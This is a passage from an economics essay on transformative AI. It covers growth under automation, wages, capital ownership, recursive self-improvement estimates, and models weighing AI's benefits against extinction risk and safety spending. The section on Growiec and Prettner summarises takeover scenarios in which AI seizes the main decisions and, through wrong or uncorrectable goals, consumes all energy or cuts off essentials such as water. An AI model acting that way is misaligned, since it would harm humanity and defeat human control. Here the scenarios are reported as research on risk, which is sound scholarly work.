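where s is the share of output that people save and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If A is 0.5, people save 30% and 5% of machines wear out, growth is 10% a year, and output doubles about every seven years with no improvement in technology. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 25%. Continual improvement therefore makes the growth rate itself keep rising.

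If workers and machines each produce half of output at the start, the labour share falls to about 16% after ten years and 2% after thirty. Wages don't fall in this example, because each worker still produces B.

Growth would probably keep accelerating even if people saved less as they got richer. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the return on capital, ρ is the rate of pure time preference and γ is the curvature of utility. Better machines raise r, so consumption growth keeps rising unless γ also rises without limit.

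Natural resources are a more serious constraint. They receive less than 5% of income today. If their share stays constant, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to inputs that investment cannot increase. Today those inputs are labour and natural resources, which together receive about two-thirds of income, so progress of 1% a year produces growth of about 1.5%. After full automation, only natural resources would remain, and the same progress would produce growth of 20% if their share were 5%. If their share were 20%, growth would be 5%.

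If machines could do little to economise on resources, that share would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is distant, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

They also argue that full automation could arrive without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs ten times what firms would pay for it today. If its cost never falls and wages grow by 2% a year, firms will start buying it in about 115 years.

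### When some tasks still need people

The picture changes if machines can do most work but not all of it. Suppose output requires two equally important inputs, with machines supplying M and people supplying H. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half,

Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H).

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Increasing M to 10 raises output to 1.8, and making M unlimited raises it only to 2. The human input is then the only scarce one, so the labour share rises from 50% towards 100% and wages quadruple.

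The same formula shows why forecasts depend so heavily on how much work AI can do. If AI provides an unlimited supply of inputs that account for 5% of spending, output rises by about 5%. It rises tenfold if those inputs account for 90%, and a hundredfold if they account for 99%.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used bottlenecks to explain how continual automation can produce steady growth. In their model, which Trammell and Korinek summarise, output combines many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, twice as many workers are available for each task still done by people, and half as many tasks limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and machines are plentiful, output quadruples. Automating 1% of the remaining human tasks every year therefore produces growth of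 about 2% a year, close to the American average.

Past automation is thus compatible with steady growth, but we can't infer from it what would happen if machines took over the last human tasks. New human tasks may keep appearing, as they have so far. Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist sceptical of large gains from AI, focuses on production. Trammell and Korinek point out that such studies tend to neglect AI's effect on research, even though research jobs are among the most exposed to language models. AI could have a small effect on current production but a larger effect on the growth of technology.

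### When AI automates only research

The earlier equation for ideas used β to measure how quickly they get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek add λ (lambda), which measures how much extra researchers speed up progress:

growth rate of ideas = constant × R^λ/A^β,

where A now stands for the stock of ideas. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers, R, less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by λ/β%.

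Automating research creates a feedback loop, because better technology makes society richer and a richer society can afford more artificial researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate a return to research of about one-third. A 1% improvement in technology then pays for 1% more research, which improves technology by another third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on. These improvements add up to 1.5%, so the loop raises long-run growth by half but does not cause an explosion. If the return is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates without limit.

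| Return to research | Basis for the estimate | Growth in technology before automation, with population growth of 1% | After automating research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Whole economy | 0.33% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 3/5 | Whole economy, allowing for the falling average ability of researchers | 0.6% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Above 1 | AI software | Above 1% a year | Accelerates without limit |
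| 5 | Semiconductors | 5% a year | Accelerates without limit |

The figures in the last two rows come from single industries and may include progress that depended on other industries. They would apply to the whole economy only if the number of artificial researchers depended mainly on software and chips. Useful research may also require information from ordinary economic activity, in which case the pace of the economy would eventually limit progress.

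Even with a return of one-third, research could speed up greatly for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. Faster research could also bring forward the automation of production, in which case a temporary burst would have permanent effects.

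However, estimates of the returns to research based on past data may not hold if research effort surges suddenly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models wrongly assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests depend on the results of others. Simulators, faster chips and better ways to coordinate AI agents let more researchers work usefully at once, but these must be developed first.

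If these tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer or may not happen. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but hardly anyone has studied how quickly such tools improve. Competition could also limit an explosion, since a company has less reason to pay for an invention that a better one will soon replace.

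Automating production as well as research removes much of this uncertainty. Machines can then multiply even if technology doesn't improve, and in the standard model this provides enough extra research to overcome any constant β. Even if technological progress has a maximum speed, growth still accelerates, because machines build more machines and each generation is better than the last.

### Wages when the labour share shrinks

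The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker rises tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 12%, the average wage doubles, but if the share falls to 3%, the average wage halves.

Wages depend first on how closely machines can replace people. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, a hundredfold increase in output from better or more numerous machines raises wages tenfold, because people remain slightly different from machines and become relatively scarce. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, extra machines have no effect on wages.

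A fixed supply of natural resources worsens the outlook for workers, because they compete for it with a growing number of machines. With a resource share of 5%, wages still rise as machines improve if the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is below 20. Above 20, wages fall, and they approach zero if substitution is perfect.

Robots can also draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another. If a third of the human sector's income goes to equipment and robots become 10% more productive each year, wages fall unless the technology that people work with improves by more than 5% a year.

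Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages could rise during most of the transition and fall near its end. While some tasks still need people, automation makes those tasks more valuable, which raises wages. Workers lose this benefit once machines can do the remaining tasks too. Rising wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that wages will stay high afterwards. Trammell and Korinek caution that we can't determine from existing data how low the final wage would be. Korinek also expects some demand for human workers to persist where customers care that a person is doing the work, as in childcare, sport and religious services.

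### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns the capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages and lowered returns, but will probably be right once machines can replace labour.

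The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for public shareholdings. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and for many others the main asset is a house, which would gain little from automation. Small differences in saving would also compound. In the machine economy above, a family that saves 30% of its income gets richer by 10% a year, and one that saves 20% gets richer by 5%. If they start with equal wealth, the first is twelve times as rich as the second after 50 years.

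Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine foreign machinery and know-how with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that without unprecedented generosity from the rich, a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. He argues that this would require capital either to substitute perfectly for labour or to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if returns stay high enough to cover depreciation and persuade people to keep saving, however much capital accumulates. He thinks a scarce input such as land could prevent this, and so could rapid progress, because new machines quickly make old ones obsolete. Capital's share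 might then stop at 60 or 70%. He adds that as long as labour still matters, a tax on capital would hurt workers by leaving them with less equipment.

The argument about land holds if technology stands still. But in Trammell and Korinek's model, steady technological progress keeps capital growing despite the fixed supply of land, and the labour share still falls to zero. Obsolescence is harder to assess. It makes investors demand a higher return, but a chip that loses half its price when a better one comes out can still do the same calculations. In the example above, machines produce half their own value each year, which would leave a good return even after heavy losses from obsolescence, but nobody knows whether a real automated economy would be that productive. Albrecht's objection to the tax is strongest during the transition, while Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with the period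 after it.

### Is AI already speeding up research?

The return to research also determines whether AI can accelerate its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would speed up without any growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

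They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must increase research effort by at least 1%, which means a full point must increase it by at least about 15%.

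The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the scores of the AI company Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and human work is only one part of research, so the true figure could be well below 9%.

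Other plausible numbers reverse the result, though. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The 9% gain per point is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the increase would have been about 19% for each of them. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

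AI companies are using more AI in their research. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster useful discoveries arrive.

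A more direct test gave weaker results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked six models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, and according to The Decoder, AI agents have so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots, which are most useful while there is low-hanging fruit.

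Bottlenecks can also limit progress within AI research. If training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, nearly eliminating the computing power used by one only doubles efficiency. AI would then have to improve the other step to keep progress accelerating. New algorithms may also deliver their full benefit only with more computing power, which takes longer to build.

### Has it reached the wider economy?

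Output shows little sign of accelerating. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that growth is not rising and that any increase in capital's share of income is modest.

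These data are better evidence about AI's effects so far than about what will happen next. If research is automated first, AI could improve rapidly before economic statistics change much. It could also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, without becoming much more useful elsewhere. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth.

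Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, could fail to reflect a real acceleration. Statisticians calculate its growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose automation increases the supply of familiar goods by 30% a year, but people now spend only a tenth of their income on them and the rest on new goods whose supply grows by 1% a year. Measured growth would be 3.9%. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that measured growth can slow even while the economy's capacity to produce grows much faster than before.

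## How much extinction risk would the gains from AI justify?

Suppose that advanced AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might also kill everyone. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) studies this choice with two small models. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, not the journal version. Jones wanted to know which assumptions most affect whether society should shut AI down, and a few have a very large effect. He did not try to settle the question itself, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

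### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g and the hazard rate is δ. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once: either everyone dies immediately, or people enjoy the higher consumption for ever. With N people, pure time preference of ρ and initial consumption of c₀,

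expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g in every later year. It also adds a probability δ of losing all those years, each worth v times a year's consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, so the planner should switch the AI off when

v = g/δ.

Population and pure time preference don't affect how long the AI should run, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. With growth of 10% and a hazard rate of 1%, it should run until a life-year is worth ten years of consumption. A life-year is worth about six today, and how long it takes to reach ten depends on the curvature of utility, γ.

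| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption, which is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. With γ = 2, the planner stops after consumption has risen by 57%.

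If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A life-year is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. The planner uses the AI only if the hazard rate is below about 1.7%. Both the 1% and 2% rates are invented, and both fall well within the real uncertainty about the danger, so we cannot use the model to decide whether to use AI for decades or not at all.

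With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer per year. The yearly hazards over the whole run add up to 1 − 6δ/g, which rises as the yearly hazard δ falls. At 0.5% a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, accepting a 50% chance of extinction to make people more than a million times richer. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, however low the yearly hazard is.

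Jones also suspects that the benefits and dangers go together, because an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity. In his model, an AI that is twice as productive and twice as dangerous runs for half as long, so final consumption and total risk are unchanged.

People with the same utility function would still disagree about the gamble if their consumption differed. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. At a hazard rate of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would not want to run it at all. Extinction would kill both of them, so they cannot each choose the risk they prefer.

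### What if the economy would grow anyway?

The first model assumes that growth stops when the AI is switched off. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online essay that summarises and extends Jones's paper, Tom Houlden instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and he spreads the danger over the time the AI is in use. With γ close to 1, these changes shorten the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

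The logarithmic case shows why. If the economy grows at g₀ without AI, the planner should stop when

v = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

The gain from AI is now only the extra growth, g − g₀. Extinction also destroys more, because people would have become richer even without AI. With growth of 10% under AI and 2% without it, a hazard rate of 1% and pure time preference of 4%, the planner stops when v reaches 7.5, after 15 years. With pure time preference of 1%, the threshold is 6 and the planner never starts. With γ = 2, the planner never uses the AI unless pure time preference is above 7%. Ordinary growth matters less if AI raises growth to 30%, because 2% is then small by comparison.

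### A single gamble

Jones's second model offers one choice: adopt AI permanently or never use it. Adoption brings a one-off risk of immediate extinction. If people survive, consumption grows faster year by year. The planner should adopt AI if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI and no extinction).

The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so births increase future welfare and deaths reduce it. The effective discount rate, r, is therefore pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets it at 2%, of which the death rate contributes 1 percentage point. With γ = 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption today, welfare per person now alive is

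7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were already at the upper limit of utility, and the second is the welfare lost while utility is still rising toward that limit. Without AI, growth is 2% and welfare is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, growth is 10% and welfare is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Even a singularity, Jones's term for infinite consumption starting immediately, would only remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3 and raise the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

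| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. This preference is a judgement about which conclusions are reasonable, since the evidence on γ does not rule out 1.

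### Why longer lives change the answer

The last two columns of the table show the case where AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Extra consumption adds little for people whose utility is already near the limit, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of utility, however rich they are. This is why Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units". If utility were constant, halving the death rate would lower r from 2% to 1.5%, and the planner would accept a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Longer lives therefore account for most of the 29%, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points.

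If AI raised life expectancy only from 100 years to 110, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 would be about 9%, nearly twice the figure without any medical benefit. Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, which is slightly above that limit but well below the limit if AI doubled life expectancy.

The comparison also assumes that death rates would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine halved them in 50 years, AI would only bring that benefit forward, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 20%.

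### Why patience can support either choice

Without longer lives, giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is

r/(7 × (r + 2%)).

As r approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. AI offers only a temporary advantage, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility anyway, while the value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit as r falls. In Jones's example, cutting r from 2% to 0.55% reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%.

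If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A steady, permanent benefit is worth 11 times as much at 0.05% as at 0.55%, so about a one in eleven chance of survival is enough to justify the gamble.

Most of that elevenfold difference comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, the population would be almost 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. Because the planner counts every additional life, it is willing to risk human extinction for a larger population.

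Jones argues that this feature is unimportant and offers a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles welfare, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. Large risks can therefore be acceptable without endless population growth, but the difference between 50% and 91% matters. Houlden describes a version of the model in which individuals discount their own future years at 1%, separately from any discounting of later generations. Infinite consumption and a doubled lifespan then justify a risk of about 25%.

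Houlden also shows how population growth affects Jones's first model. If AI raises population growth by n while it runs, the planner subtracts n from the hazard rate and stops when v = g/(δ − n). If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never stops. More generally, a planner who maximises expected total welfare should accept a gamble with equal chances of extinction and of slightly more than doubling that total, and should accept it again every time it is offered. After ten rounds, humanity would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of still existing. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the rule.

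Greater patience can also raise the acceptable risk from AI without any change in death rates, if utility has no upper limit. With logarithmic utility, growth of 10% adds more utility each year than growth of 2%, so the advantage keeps widening. As the discount rate r approaches zero, the acceptable risk rises towards 80%.

### Is extinction like many separate deaths?

Jones's planner treats the loss of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Whether they are equivalent depends on how population behaves after a disaster. In the second model, births are proportional to the number of people alive. If a tenth of the population dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller, so the total loss equals the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction. Real populations, however, have often recovered from wars and epidemics. If the survivors replaced the lost tenth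 within a century, most later generations would be no smaller than before, while a 10% chance of extinction would still remove a tenth of the expected value of all of them. A planner who cared about those generations would then consider the extinction risk far worse.

The comparison matters most for the high cutoffs in the table, because they come from weighing extinction against ordinary deaths. It also separates people alive today from future people, whom the planner adds together. People alive today would receive much of the benefit of longer lives, but future people would bear most of the loss if humanity ended. Someone who cared only about people alive today could reasonably accept far more risk than someone who cared about both groups.

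### What if society can wait?

Both models also leave out safety research. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk is still falling, and to apply his cutoffs only once further work would no longer reduce it. A cutoff of 4.9% therefore doesn't justify taking a 4% risk today if a few years of work could reduce it to 1%.

Waiting can be valuable even if it does not make AI safer. Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which shows that society may do best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and costs if some of the costs are irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody could reverse the decision after discovering that the technology was too dangerous.

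Jones's second model can illustrate the value of testing AI before adopting it. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be safe or to carry an 8% risk of extinction, so the average risk is 4%. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, adopting it immediately raises expected welfare by about 0.9%. If five years of testing would reveal which kind of AI it is, the planner could wait and adopt it only if it is safe. That plan raises expected welfare by about 2.1%, even though it delays the benefits by five years and has a 50% chance of producing none. Society would have much less reason to wait if it could undo the damage from a bad AI.

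Houlden considers pauses that do make AI safer, assuming growth of 30% and a hazard rate of 1% once the AI is running. He first examines a six-month pause that cuts the hazard rate by 5 or 10%. He finds that it raises welfare only when utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the cut is 10%. The biggest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In his other cases, the lost growth outweighs the extra safety.

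He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard rate falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original table, a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner was either patient or had weakly curved utility. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code, which had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the table had missed.

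The correction makes a pause look much better for a planner with strongly curved utility. With γ = 2, pure time preference of 2% and a hazard rate that falls by 20% a year during the pause, a planner who starts immediately should run the AI for about 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4%. After a ten-year pause, the hazard rate is 0.14%, so the planner can run the AI for about eight years at a total risk of 1.1%. People end up far richer, and the pause nearly triples the benefit of having AI.

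This result depends on the assumption that the hazard rate falls simply because time passes. Houlden warns that a pause would lower the rate only if it came with investment in safety. Delay can also prolong exposure to dangers from existing technology, which neither he nor Jones includes.

### When the danger comes later

Jones's second model assumes that anyone who survives the introduction of AI is safe from it for ever. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for later disasters. The title uses a popular expression for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They break that probability into steps: AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, takes over the main decisions, and either has the wrong goals from the start or cannot correct goals that later prove harmful. Their formula is

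p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The probability that its goals are wrong from the start is p₃, and p₄ is the probability that initially good goals cannot be corrected. If all four were one half, p(doom) would be about 19%.

Some of the disasters they describe happen immediately, as when an AI uses all available energy for something people don't care about. Others take time. An AI might maximise only part of what people need, and later discover how to save resources by cutting off something essential that its goals left out, such as fresh water. Humanity might also come to depend completely on an AI that one day stops working.

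Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with growth of 5 to 40% a year after one. With 30% growth after the takeover, pure time preference of 3% and logarithmic utility, a social planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction at least 42 years after the takeover. If marginal utility falls faster as consumption rises (γ = 2 rather than 1), the planner would accept an immediate risk of only about 1 in 87,000, or certain extinction at least 379 years after the takeover.

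The second pair of numbers is far more cautious than anything in Jones's paper, mostly because it rests on a much higher value for a year of life. The model behind it sets utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to stay alive, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 2, a life-year is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. At Jones's annual consumption figure of $40,000, that is almost $1.9 billion per life-year, while workers' wages imply about $250,000.

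| What the planner would accept, with growth of 30% | γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner | γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner | γ = 2, with a life-year worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% | 7.8% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 42 years | 379 years | 85 years |

The last column repeats their calculation with Jones's value of a life-year. The planner is still much more cautious than with logarithmic utility, but no longer requires near-perfect safety. Their results with logarithmic utility change less, because a life-year is worth about 11 years of consumption in that case.

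One of their conclusions cannot be right. They write that with γ = 2, the planner would accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 30% risk of later extinction, if the later extinction came at least 1,785 years after the takeover. But the immediate risk alone removes 30% of expected welfare, and in their model the faster growth adds back only about a thousandth of 1%, so no delay of the later extinction could make up for the loss.

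They also consider a hazard rate that rises steadily as people get richer, with an AI that never responds to it. With γ = 2, they find that the planner would accept none of this risk. With logarithmic utility and growth of 30%, the planner would accept a hazard rate that starts at about 0.9% a year and rises by about 0.026 percentage points each year. Humanity would then last only about 50 years on average, so the result depends heavily on how little the planner values later generations.

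Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 2 more realistic for individuals, but they also examine the logarithmic case because the heads of a few AI companies may make the decision. These leaders' past success suggests that they are less averse to risk than most people, and competition may also push them to gamble. Their reasoning may help predict how much risk society will run, but it does not show that the public would accept that risk.

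Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure is the value of removing the risk entirely, so a government can't use it alone to decide how much to spend when each extra dollar reduces the risk only slightly.

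## How much should society spend to reduce existential risk?

To set a safety budget, a government needs to know what survival is worth and how much an extra dollar improves the chance of it. In his 2025 paper on AI, Jones estimates the value of survival. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, removing it would be worth $5,000 per person each year, or slightly more than 5% of GDP. This estimate counts only people alive today.

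Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was short. In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. But a budget also depends on how many deaths the money prevents, and neither comparison accounts for that.

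### How Jones's model sets the budget

In the model, people choose what share of their income, s, to spend on safety in each of the next T years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. The probability of extinction is

risk = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)],

where p₀ is the risk if people spend nothing and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending is ξ (xi), the fraction of this removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline case, p₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. One year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's would cut it to 0.625%.

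People should increase spending until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth as much to them as the safety it buys. Jones assumes a γ of 2 and values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, with a reduction because people will be older when the danger arrives.

| Scenario | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
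| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds a future population as large as today's, and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

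Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, or 18.4% when future people counted. In a third of the simulations that ignored future people, the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. As an approximation, people in the model should spend something only if

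ξ × T × W > 1,

where W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after the adjustment for age and discounting. W is therefore 0.5% of 120, or 0.6, and the product is 3. If the initial risk were only 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and people should spend nothing.

### A mismatch between costs and benefits

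These results conflict with Jones's own short calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The discrepancy comes from the T in the condition above. Ten years of spending reduce risk by roughly ten times as much as one year does, but they also cost ten times as much. Jones's equations include ten years of benefits and only one year of costs, because they measure income over the whole decade but value a life in single years of consumption. With ten years of costs, T cancels out, and spending is worthwhile only if ξ × W is above 1, whereas in the baseline case it is 0.3.

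With this correction, the best budget is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. It is also zero in most of the simulations that ignore future people. Jones was still presenting the original figures in August 2025.

Large budgets are still justified if the initial risk is higher. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is optimal in the corrected model once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best budget is about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and about 16% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* gives reasons to be wary of these answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to wording. Some critics also thought the questions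 assumed too much about the danger.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates the costs and benefits of a list of policies instead of choosing a share of GDP to spend. It considers events that would kill at least 5 billion people, a broader category than existential catastrophe. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war (5%), it puts the total risk at about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

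Their list includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these policies to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the Department of Transportation's lowest value of about $7 million per life. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefits are still worth $646 billion, and about four-fifths of them go to Americans alive today.

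Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. Both reductions are judgements, however. Shulman and Thornley defend the lower one by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the policies break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points.

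The evidence is better for pandemics, which account for more than 90% of the cost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic policies would cost. This argument doesn't rely on an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

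### What does concern for the distant future add?

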